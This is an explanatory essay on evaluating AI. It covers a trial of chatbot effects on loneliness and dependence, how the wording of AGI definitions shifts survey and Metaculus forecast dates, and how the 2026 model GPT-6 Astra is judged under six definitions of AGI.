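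The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. Still, most of the about 6,000 power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional conversations were concentrated in roughly the top tenth, and for a few people they made up more than half of all conversations.

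In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did also tended to have more emotional conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples and describe the results as broad statistics rather than accurate labels for single conversations.

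They also followed the power users over time. Emotional use stayed level or fell for most of them and rose for a small group. The data cannot show why it rose. The chatbot itself may have caused the increase, or these users may have turned to it for support after a divorce or job loss.

### The four-week trial

To separate such explanations, the researchers ran a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets which version. They recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to each one who completed the study. Participants had to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of them finished. Each person got one of three chatbots and one of three kinds of task, which makes nine groups of about 109 people:

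- The chatbot was text only, a voice with a warm and engaging manner, or a voice with a neutral and professional one.
- The task was a daily personal topic (such as a treasured memory), a daily practical topic (such as budgeting), or a free choice.

Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), time and closeness with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, such as compulsive use (1 to 5).

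Random assignment showed that ordinary usage data can be misleading. In an earlier sample of about 399,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, text conversations contained more emotional cues than spoken ones. The results probably differ because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

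The main causal question was whether the assigned chatbot or task changed the four outcomes, and the team's accounts differ. Phang and colleagues report that, after adjustment for time spent, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text. Fang and colleagues (2025) give the full analysis of the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Their abstract, which they appear to have revised since, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

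There is good reason to prefer the more cautious version, because people assigned a voice chatbot chose to use it for longer, and adjusting for usage time, which the assignment itself influences, can create a difference that isn't there. Suppose that neither chatbot affects loneliness, and that participants who are having a bad month talk to either one for 20 minutes a day. Everyone else talks for 5 minutes by text, or for 20 minutes by voice because it is more fun. Among people who talk for 20 minutes, everyone in the text group is then having a bad month, while the voice group also includes people who are not. Voice will therefore seem to protect people from loneliness. The researchers also adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, but that would not account for a bad month that began later.

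The clearest pattern in the trial was that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot, whatever their assigned condition, ended the month lonelier, less sociable, more dependent and with more problematic use. This is a correlation, because the trial did not assign the extra time. Causation may partly run the other way, since people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

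| Finding | What supports it | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| No significant effect of the assigned chatbot or task | Comparison of random groups | Yes, though small effects could have gone unnoticed |
| On average, people were less lonely but socialised less after four weeks | Before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot | No, since the season or the holidays could explain it |
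| Heavier users had worse outcomes | Comparison of people who chose how much to use it | No |
| People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it | Questionnaires at the end | No |

A trial that randomly assigned some people to stop using chatbots, or to use them for an hour a day, would come much closer to answering the question most people care about. Assigning heavy use would be hard to justify if the researchers expected it to do harm. The actual trial also relied on people's own reports, and more than 60% of its recruits dropped out. If those who left had reacted differently to the chatbot, the results apply only to those who stayed.

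### Clinicians disagree about good replies

A company can ask experts whether each reply is good instead of waiting for outcomes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies as desirable or undesirable, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

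Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved half the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time. Correcting for this would put the reported range at 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. There is no answer key for the best reply to someone who prefers a chatbot to their friends. One clinician may want the model to mention real friendships straight away, while another may think this will make the person feel rejected. Either could be right, and the best reply may depend on the person.

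OpenAI therefore wrote guides to desirable behaviour and had outside experts review them. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader found that a new version of GPT-5 complied with the guide 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. This score measures agreement with OpenAI's guide, so a clinician who disputes the guide has no reason to accept the score as evidence of progress. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence. They found 42% fewer undesirable replies on the same topic from the new model than from GPT-4o. Experts often disagree about single replies, but their ratings of hundreds of replies can still show that one model is better than another.

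Even counting the people at risk is hard. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 12% of the flags would be right. A small change in the false alarm rate would greatly change the estimate, and OpenAI warns that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve.

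### Why one score is not enough

Effects on people take time to appear, and the product changes in the meantime. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. A four-week trial can barely finish before the next update, and a year-long study would cover several models. Testing single replies is faster but misses slow changes. OpenAI notes, in its account of how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, that warning signs can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary ones.

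An average can also hide serious harm to a small group of users. Suppose that a chatbot makes 95% of its users less lonely by 0.05 points and the other 5% lonelier by a full point. Average loneliness then rises by only 0.0025 points (0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.05). A trial can miss a rarer problem altogether. If 0.15% of people form a very strong attachment, a trial with 981 participants should include only one or two of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

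The same model can also behave differently in two products. The trial's two voices differed only in their instructions, yet automated labelling marked about 43% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. Memory, reminders to take a break and limits on use could also change how a chatbot affects its users. A score would therefore apply to the model and its settings together, as a capability score does to a model and its harness.

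Finally, somebody has to decide what is good for a person. Participants in the trial ended up less lonely on average but also socialised less. Whether they were better off depends on how much each change matters and whether they had enjoyed the socialising they gave up. Dependence on a chatbot may be a serious problem for a teenager with friends nearby but acceptable for a housebound widower. Phang and colleagues describe a model that encourages a discouraged user to keep learning a language with it. This influences what the user wants, which sounds like manipulation, but the user chose to learn the language.

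User preference does not settle such questions either, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without its "safety summaries", a feature for sensitive conversations. A test based only on which reply people preferred would not measure the feature's benefit, even if it occasionally saved a life.

### Part of general intelligence, or a separate matter?

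The case for including emotional skill in a test of AGI is fairly strong. People use it constantly, Google DeepMind lists social cognition among its ten faculties, and Schlegel and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that language models are candidates for AGI. However, *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* treats emotional intelligence as something an AI agent needs in addition to general intelligence.

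Effects on users are harder to include in a definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues argued that such a definition should concern what a system can do, whether or not it has been deployed, but a chatbot affects users only when people use it. It would also be odd to call a model less intelligent because its maker rewrote its instructions and users grew more attached to it. On this view, loneliness and dependence belong in a safety assessment. In line with this view, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models in October 2025.

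The opposite view is that these systems are general, so people can use them in ways their makers did not plan. OpenAI found that many people were asking its general assistant for deeply personal advice, which it said had not been a primary focus a year earlier. An assessment that covers only the intended tasks will miss uses like this. Fang and colleagues call for a new benchmark centred on psychosocial outcomes to judge how chatbots affect people, but they do not propose it as a measure of intelligence.

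AGI tests modelled on I.Q. tests can reasonably leave out social and emotional effects on users, but tests based on an economic definition of AGI can't leave them out entirely. Counsellors, teachers and nurses do economically valuable work, and much of its value depends on how it affects their clients, pupils and patients. A counsellor whose clients become more isolated every month is doing the job badly, even if she would score 81% on the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used. Anyone who claims that a machine outperforms people at counselling therefore needs evidence of how its clients fare.

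## Surveys and forecasts: how the wording of AGI moves the expected date

Every forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on a definition of AGI. If similar groups answer under two different wordings, the difference between their expected dates roughly measures, in years, how much the wording matters.

### Every task or every occupation

The cleanest evidence comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. Most of them work at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They asked when two things would become possible:

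- "High-level machine intelligence" means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- "Full automation of labor" means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases they told participants to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about what is feasible rather than what employers have adopted.

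The two definitions mean almost the same thing. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation only by 2116, a gap of 69 years.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If being able to do every task implies being able to do every occupation, then by any given date the second must be at least as likely as the first. Yet participants gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, and a much lower chance of being able to do every occupation for decades after that.

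Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That might explain some of the delay, but participants would have to consider a serious disruption very likely for it to explain most of the 69-year gap. The other difference is that participants answered several questions about specific occupations before giving a date for all occupations. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than somebody who reads "every task" and thinks of a typical task.

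The participants who had to think of the hardest case may have given a more careful estimate than 2047, because "every" includes that case.

### How the survey produced a date

Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 15% took part. They paid participants and found no sign that people with unusual opinions were much more likely to reply. Only 7.6% of participants said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Most of the others probably had no settled date in mind, so the wording could influence their answers more.

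Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The format should make no difference, but for high-level machine intelligence the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The survey used both formats for both definitions, and the published dates combine the formats, so the format does not explain the 69-year gap between the definitions.

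To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, and this date can change a lot when only a few people change their minds. Suppose six of ten researchers are certain of 2040 and four are certain of 2150. The average probability reaches 60% in 2040, so the published date is 2040. If two of the six switch to 2150, the average in 2040 is 40% and the published date becomes 2150.

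Real answers are less extreme, but the gap in the survey also depends heavily on which probability level one compares. Participants gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years instead of 69. The 69-year gap therefore does not mean that a typical researcher expects machines to master every job 69 years after they master every task.

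### Four surveys with the same gap

AI Impacts has asked about both definitions in four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which had 352 participants. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports on the fourth. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

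| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has lasted through eight years of progress and several changes in who took part, so it is not a fluke of one sample. It is also larger than the shift that followed recent news. In the 2023 survey, the expected date was 69 years later when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks, whereas the date for every task moved 13 years earlier over fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT.

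Portfolio notes that the newest figures were more than 18 months out of date when AI Impacts published them, so they reflect none of the models released in 2025 or 2026. The survey's researchers also think it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

Even specialists sometimes mix up the definitions behind these dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap to show how wording changes the answers. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey's definition is much stricter and requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader of the review would expect machines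 to meet the looser definition decades earlier, and so would see nothing strange in the gap.

The abbreviation HLMI causes similar trouble. AI Impacts uses it for "high-level machine intelligence", but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a 2019 survey, uses it for "human-level machine intelligence". Machines reach human level in that survey when they can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks, which may well determine the date under the AI Impacts definition.

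### Metaculus and its two lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, uses specific tests instead of general wording. In January 2020, a user called Anthony wrote one of its best-known questions, originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The title now refers to a "weakly general" AI system, so anyone who quotes the forecast today is giving a date for something less than the AGI named in the original title.

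To count as weakly general, a single system has to meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguably met, but the Loebner contest no longer runs |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Well within reach of current models |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Ability reached, but outsiders can't check the limit on training data |
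| Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | Probably the main obstacle |

The Winograd challenge tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the cup did not fit in the box because it was too small", for example, "it" must be the box. This was a serious test of common sense in 2020, but language models have since become so good at such sentences that the results now reveal little about their abilities.

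The SAT criterion has become outdated in a different way. GPT-5 already scored full marks for mathematics in the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the 75th percentile is no longer hard. But the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data dates from a time when developers could plausibly know what that data contained. Today's models learn from huge collections of text that very likely include many more exams, and companies seldom publish what they used. Read strictly, the criterion could exclude a model that does far harder maths.

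GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both passed Jones and Bergen's version of the Turing test. Whether that version is "of the kind" that would have won the prize is a matter of judgement, and there are no longer contest judges to decide.

The remaining criterion is the video game, Montezuma's Revenge. Leading models have become good at the turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3, but in this game the player has to time jumps and avoid moving enemies. Someone also has to test one system on all four criteria within the stated limits, and no AI company has much to gain from doing so. The question could therefore stay open for some time after a capable system exists.

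A second Metaculus question asks about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet with play money, quotes the rule that one unified system must meet every criterion and that at least some people can meet each of them. There are again four:

| Criterion | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Much stricter than any test by Jones and Bergen |
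| Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment | Probably the main obstacle |
| Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer benchmark devised by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject | Nearly or already met |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single attempt at each | Probably met |

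The last two criteria use benchmarks from around 2021, and developers have moved on to much harder ones. Still, errors in the answer key, like those in ImageNet, could keep even a perfect system below the 75% minimum in some subject.

The Ferrari requirement differs from the other three because it tests physical skills, which Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. both left out of their definitions of AGI. A system could fully satisfy either definition and the Metaculus question would still be open, because the system could not build a model car.

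### Why the Metaculus dates moved

Both questions were still open on 26 July 2026, when a copy of Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed these medians:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

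The October 2025 figures are from the page *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the March 2026 figure is from a copy on Longterm Wiki.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though AI models improved a great deal. The passing of time alone could have produced a larger shift, so the later date does not show that forecasters became more pessimistic. In August 2025, they gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance that it would resolve by June 2030. It was still unresolved in late July 2026. If forecasters had simply ruled out the dates that had passed and kept the relative odds of the rest, the median would have moved to about the middle of 2029, assuming that probability was spread evenly within each quartile of the forecast. The actual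 median was almost a year earlier, so this rough calculation suggests that forecasters had become slightly more optimistic.

The forecasters may also have changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can move solely because different people are forecasting.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A third source of dates is a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, together with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. For this panel, AGI is an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

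1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
2. It costs no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

This definition is much stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. A system that surpassed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers would not meet this definition if it were only average at one other desk job.

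The experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. The institute asked for these dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It had first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%.

To get a forecast without the assumption, one can multiply the two probabilities:

- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
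- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% between those years, at around 2057 if it rises steadily. This estimate is approximate because the medians of a group's separate answers do not combine exactly, but it suggests that 2050 is about seven years too early as the date by which experts give AGI an even chance.

Panelists must also predict the panel's future opinion. A panelist who expects such a system in 2045, but thinks that most colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising an earlier report after critics found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

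The institute does not use a single definition throughout. A footnote in the 2026 article requires AGI to exceed "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession may be far better than someone at the 90th percentile, so the footnote sets a harder test on that point.

### What a comparison of the dates can show

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Expected date |
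|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Agreement that AI beats top professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |

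Harder definitions don't always get later dates in this table, as the third and fourth rows show. The researchers' definition requires a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such a machine would easily meet the institute's limit on cost and would probably meet its standard of performance. It would also have to do physical work, which the institute leaves out. The researchers' definition is therefore harder in most respects, yet its date is eight years earlier.

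Something other than difficulty must explain this. The institute's panel includes economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers, and it answered about 16 months after the researchers did. The researchers were estimating when something would be feasible, while the panel was estimating when a product would be on sale and most of its members would recognise it. The table cannot show how much each of these differences contributed.

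Even identical wording can give different dates. The Manifold market uses the same criteria as Metaculus's harder question, but its expected year is 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median. That gap is as large as the one between the two Metaculus questions. Different people were forecasting, possibly at a different time. Manifold's figure is also a mean, which a few very late forecasts can raise much more than they would a median.

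At the other extreme, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The poll is small, but its definition probably explains a good part of the difference from the AI Impacts survey, because "a wide range" is much easier to satisfy than "every".

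The AI Impacts pair avoids most of these problems, since similar researchers answered questions about both definitions in the same survey and the same month. But the two definitions mean nearly the same thing, so the pair measures the effect of phrasing and does not show how many years a definition that is harder to meet would add. The Metaculus pair, with a gap of about four years, comes closer to showing that, but its second question adds a robot requirement and a stricter Turing test and also changes the other criteria, so the gap can't be attributed to any one change.

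To separate these effects, a survey could randomly split one group of respondents and give each half a definition of AGI that differs in a single clause, such as "every task" versus "90% of tasks", or "all work" versus "all desk work". Everything else, including the preceding questions, would have to stay the same.

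## GPT-6 Astra in 2026: one model under several definitions

In September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, even though they were all judging the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters who give different dates for AGI, by contrast, may be imagining different machines.

### The claims and the replies

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with those words. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", without saying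 which. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing.

The company was more cautious and made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

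Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang therefore had a reason to make the claim whether or not it was true, and he gave no definition to check it against. Business Standard notes that he had also said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so whatever his threshold is, he thought AI had crossed it about six months before Astra's release. TechSpot (2026) comments that both times he sounded like someone trying to sell more chips.

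The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* adds that Marcus shared a ten-point list and said Astra met only one or two. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says his reply referred to the ten tasks in a bet between him and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include mastering almost any new video game within hours, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. In a post copied in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks.

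The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to call Astra AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's launch post that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two statements are compatible because the benchmark covers only small, closed games.

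Two organisations then assessed Astra systematically. The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra AGI. It separated Astra's results from those of earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities that nobody seemed to have tested. It also noted that a different and more capable OpenAI model had produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a well-known open question about the equations for moving fluids. Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof, so the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do alone.

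The research firm Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. It also described four stages, starting with "competent" AGI, and now says that Astra has reached the first:

- It found that Astra builds tools, because the model wrote its own software libraries to solve unfamiliar games.
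- It judged that Astra "just barely" meets the standard for learning, because what the model learns is lost when the session ends.
- It called collaboration the weakest of the three. Current models can clarify a goal by asking questions, though unreliably, but they do not adapt to a colleague over months.

According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the libraries that Forrester cites as evidence of tool-building with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. In a maze game, for example, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize regards the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

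A larger problem is that Forrester's first stage requires a system to work well only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. This is close to the usual description of narrow AI, even though Forrester's general definition says "across domains". A company could reasonably accept every observation Forrester makes about Astra without calling the model general.

Later models brought similar disputes. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on jobs ranging from hacking a small keyboard to starting a business, and called it "almost" AGI because it fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. On 22 November, Elon Musk went further, writing that superintelligence had arrived. He did not say which model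 he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

### Astra under six definitions

Much of the evidence needed to judge Astra is missing. The table lists untested abilities separately from failures, because a model fails a test only if someone runs the test and the result is below the pass mark.

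| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | None directly; GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test | Undecided, though it could probably pass a short test | Short games, and long ones with expert interrogators |
| Learning efficiency | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Matched people on the benchmark with its maker's settings; the full definition is undecided | Learning social, physical and open-ended skills |
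| Percentile level | High scores in maths, science and coding | At least Emerging; higher levels undecided | Rank among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive profile | Scattered results, but no full set of ten scores | Undecided, though 100% is unlikely | Most of the battery, including memory over several days |
| Economic value | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Undecided | Most occupations, long unsupervised projects and physical work |
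| Forecasting criteria | Strong maths and coding scores | Not met, because nobody has shown that one system passes all the criteria | Montezuma's Revenge, the model Ferrari and the two-hour Turing test |

None of these verdicts is an outright failure. The last row is marked "not met" because the Metaculus questions stay open until a system has demonstrably passed every criterion, and an untested criterion keeps them open just as a failed one would.

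The AGI Society lists earlier GPT models as its evidence on the Turing test. Astra would probably do at least as well, but this is far from certain. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed with the help of a persona, and training a model for professional work may make it worse at playing a character such as a bored teenager.

The percentile row is undecided for a different reason. Astra may well match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which would make it Competent in *Levels of AGI*, but its benchmark scores do not establish this. Its impressive score of 97.6% in research-level maths, for example, does not measure how it ranks among tax advisers or translators.

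Even a single item in the cognitive profile can be hard to score. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for avoiding made-up facts. Live Science reports that Astra's rate of such errors was 4.2% in OpenAI's tests, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 51% in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, down from 92%. A grader might award most of the points based on OpenAI's figure but none based on Artificial Analysis's. The two tests presumably use different questions or count errors differently.

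The economic evidence is also mixed. Most desk jobs involve operating a computer, a skill tested by OSWorld 2.0. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on this test, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. However, OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, and on Artificial Analysis's own version of that test, Astra ranked well below Sol. Astra also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, but a definition based on outperforming people requires comparing that result with people's scores on the same tasks.

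### Which choice causes which disagreement

The six definitions make the five choices from the opening section differently:

| Definition | Achievement | Tasks | People | How to combine scores | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | Seeming human | Whatever the interrogator asks | The other witness | Share of games won | A persona may help |
| Learning efficiency | Learning with few actions | Unfamiliar games | Median member of the public who finished the level | Average | Two official versions |
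| Percentile level | Skilled performance | Most cognitive tasks | Adults with the skill | Reach the level on most tasks | Left open |
| Cognitive profile | Human mental abilities | Ten abilities | A well-educated adult | Average | Workarounds do not count |
| Economic value | Outperforming people at work | Economically valuable work | Presumably the people who do it | "Most" | Left open |
| Forecasting criteria | Passing named tests | Four tests | Varies by test | Pass all four | One system for all the tests |

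Huang's claim does not fit in this table because he made none of the choices publicly. Accounts of Brockman's claim differ. The Next Web reports that he used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", which does not specify which humans or which abilities. The AGI Society found no particular definition, test or threshold in either man's statement.

ARC Prize and the people who treat 99.9% as proof of AGI disagree about which tasks AGI requires. Astra has two scores because it was tested with two harnesses, but even 100% with both would not have met the foundation's definition, which covers far more than games.

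Forrester and Marcus disagree mainly about which people AI should be compared with. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then switched to a bet in which several tasks look more like superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because hardly any well-educated adults win a Nobel Prize. But the bet also combines scores differently. It allows two failures in ten, so a system could skip the Nobel and Pulitzer tasks and still pass if it managed everything else.

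Mollick and LeCun differ from the others mainly over which tasks count. Mollick counts only work done on a computer and says this leaves out most jobs, so a model could satisfy his definition without satisfying OpenAI's charter. LeCun counts driving, which Google DeepMind and Hendrycks and colleagues would exclude as a physical skill. His remark about 20 hours of practice also concerns how much training the skill takes. A car company that built a perfect driver after billions of miles of training would answer his complaint about driving but not the one about practice.

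Forrester and the AGI Society largely agree about what Astra has done but treat missing evidence differently, a disagreement that comes from none of the five choices. Forrester wanted to give its clients a verdict they could plan with, and judged the abilities it could see. The AGI Society withheld a verdict because so much was untested. Anyone who applies a definition of AGI therefore needs a rule for missing evidence. The rule could depend on which mistake would do more harm, as the threshold of a face verification gate does.

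### The argument that language models already qualify

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature comment that language models already had general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* argues that the term should require enough breadth across many kinds of task and enough depth within them. It should not require perfection or universal knowledge, since no person has either, and a machine need not think as people do or outperform everyone.

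Chen and his colleagues would judge machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's, from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. They cite GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test, along with success in mathematics, science and programming, and conclude that general intelligence best explains such a wide range of performance. If they are right, machines had already reached general intelligence before Brockman's announcement.

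The best reply is to accept their standard but question their inference. GPT-5's jagged profile showed that a model can excel at exams without being able to store new memories, which a person could hardly do. A range of successes that would be overwhelming evidence of general ability in a person is therefore weaker evidence in a machine, even if we ignore how the machine works inside.

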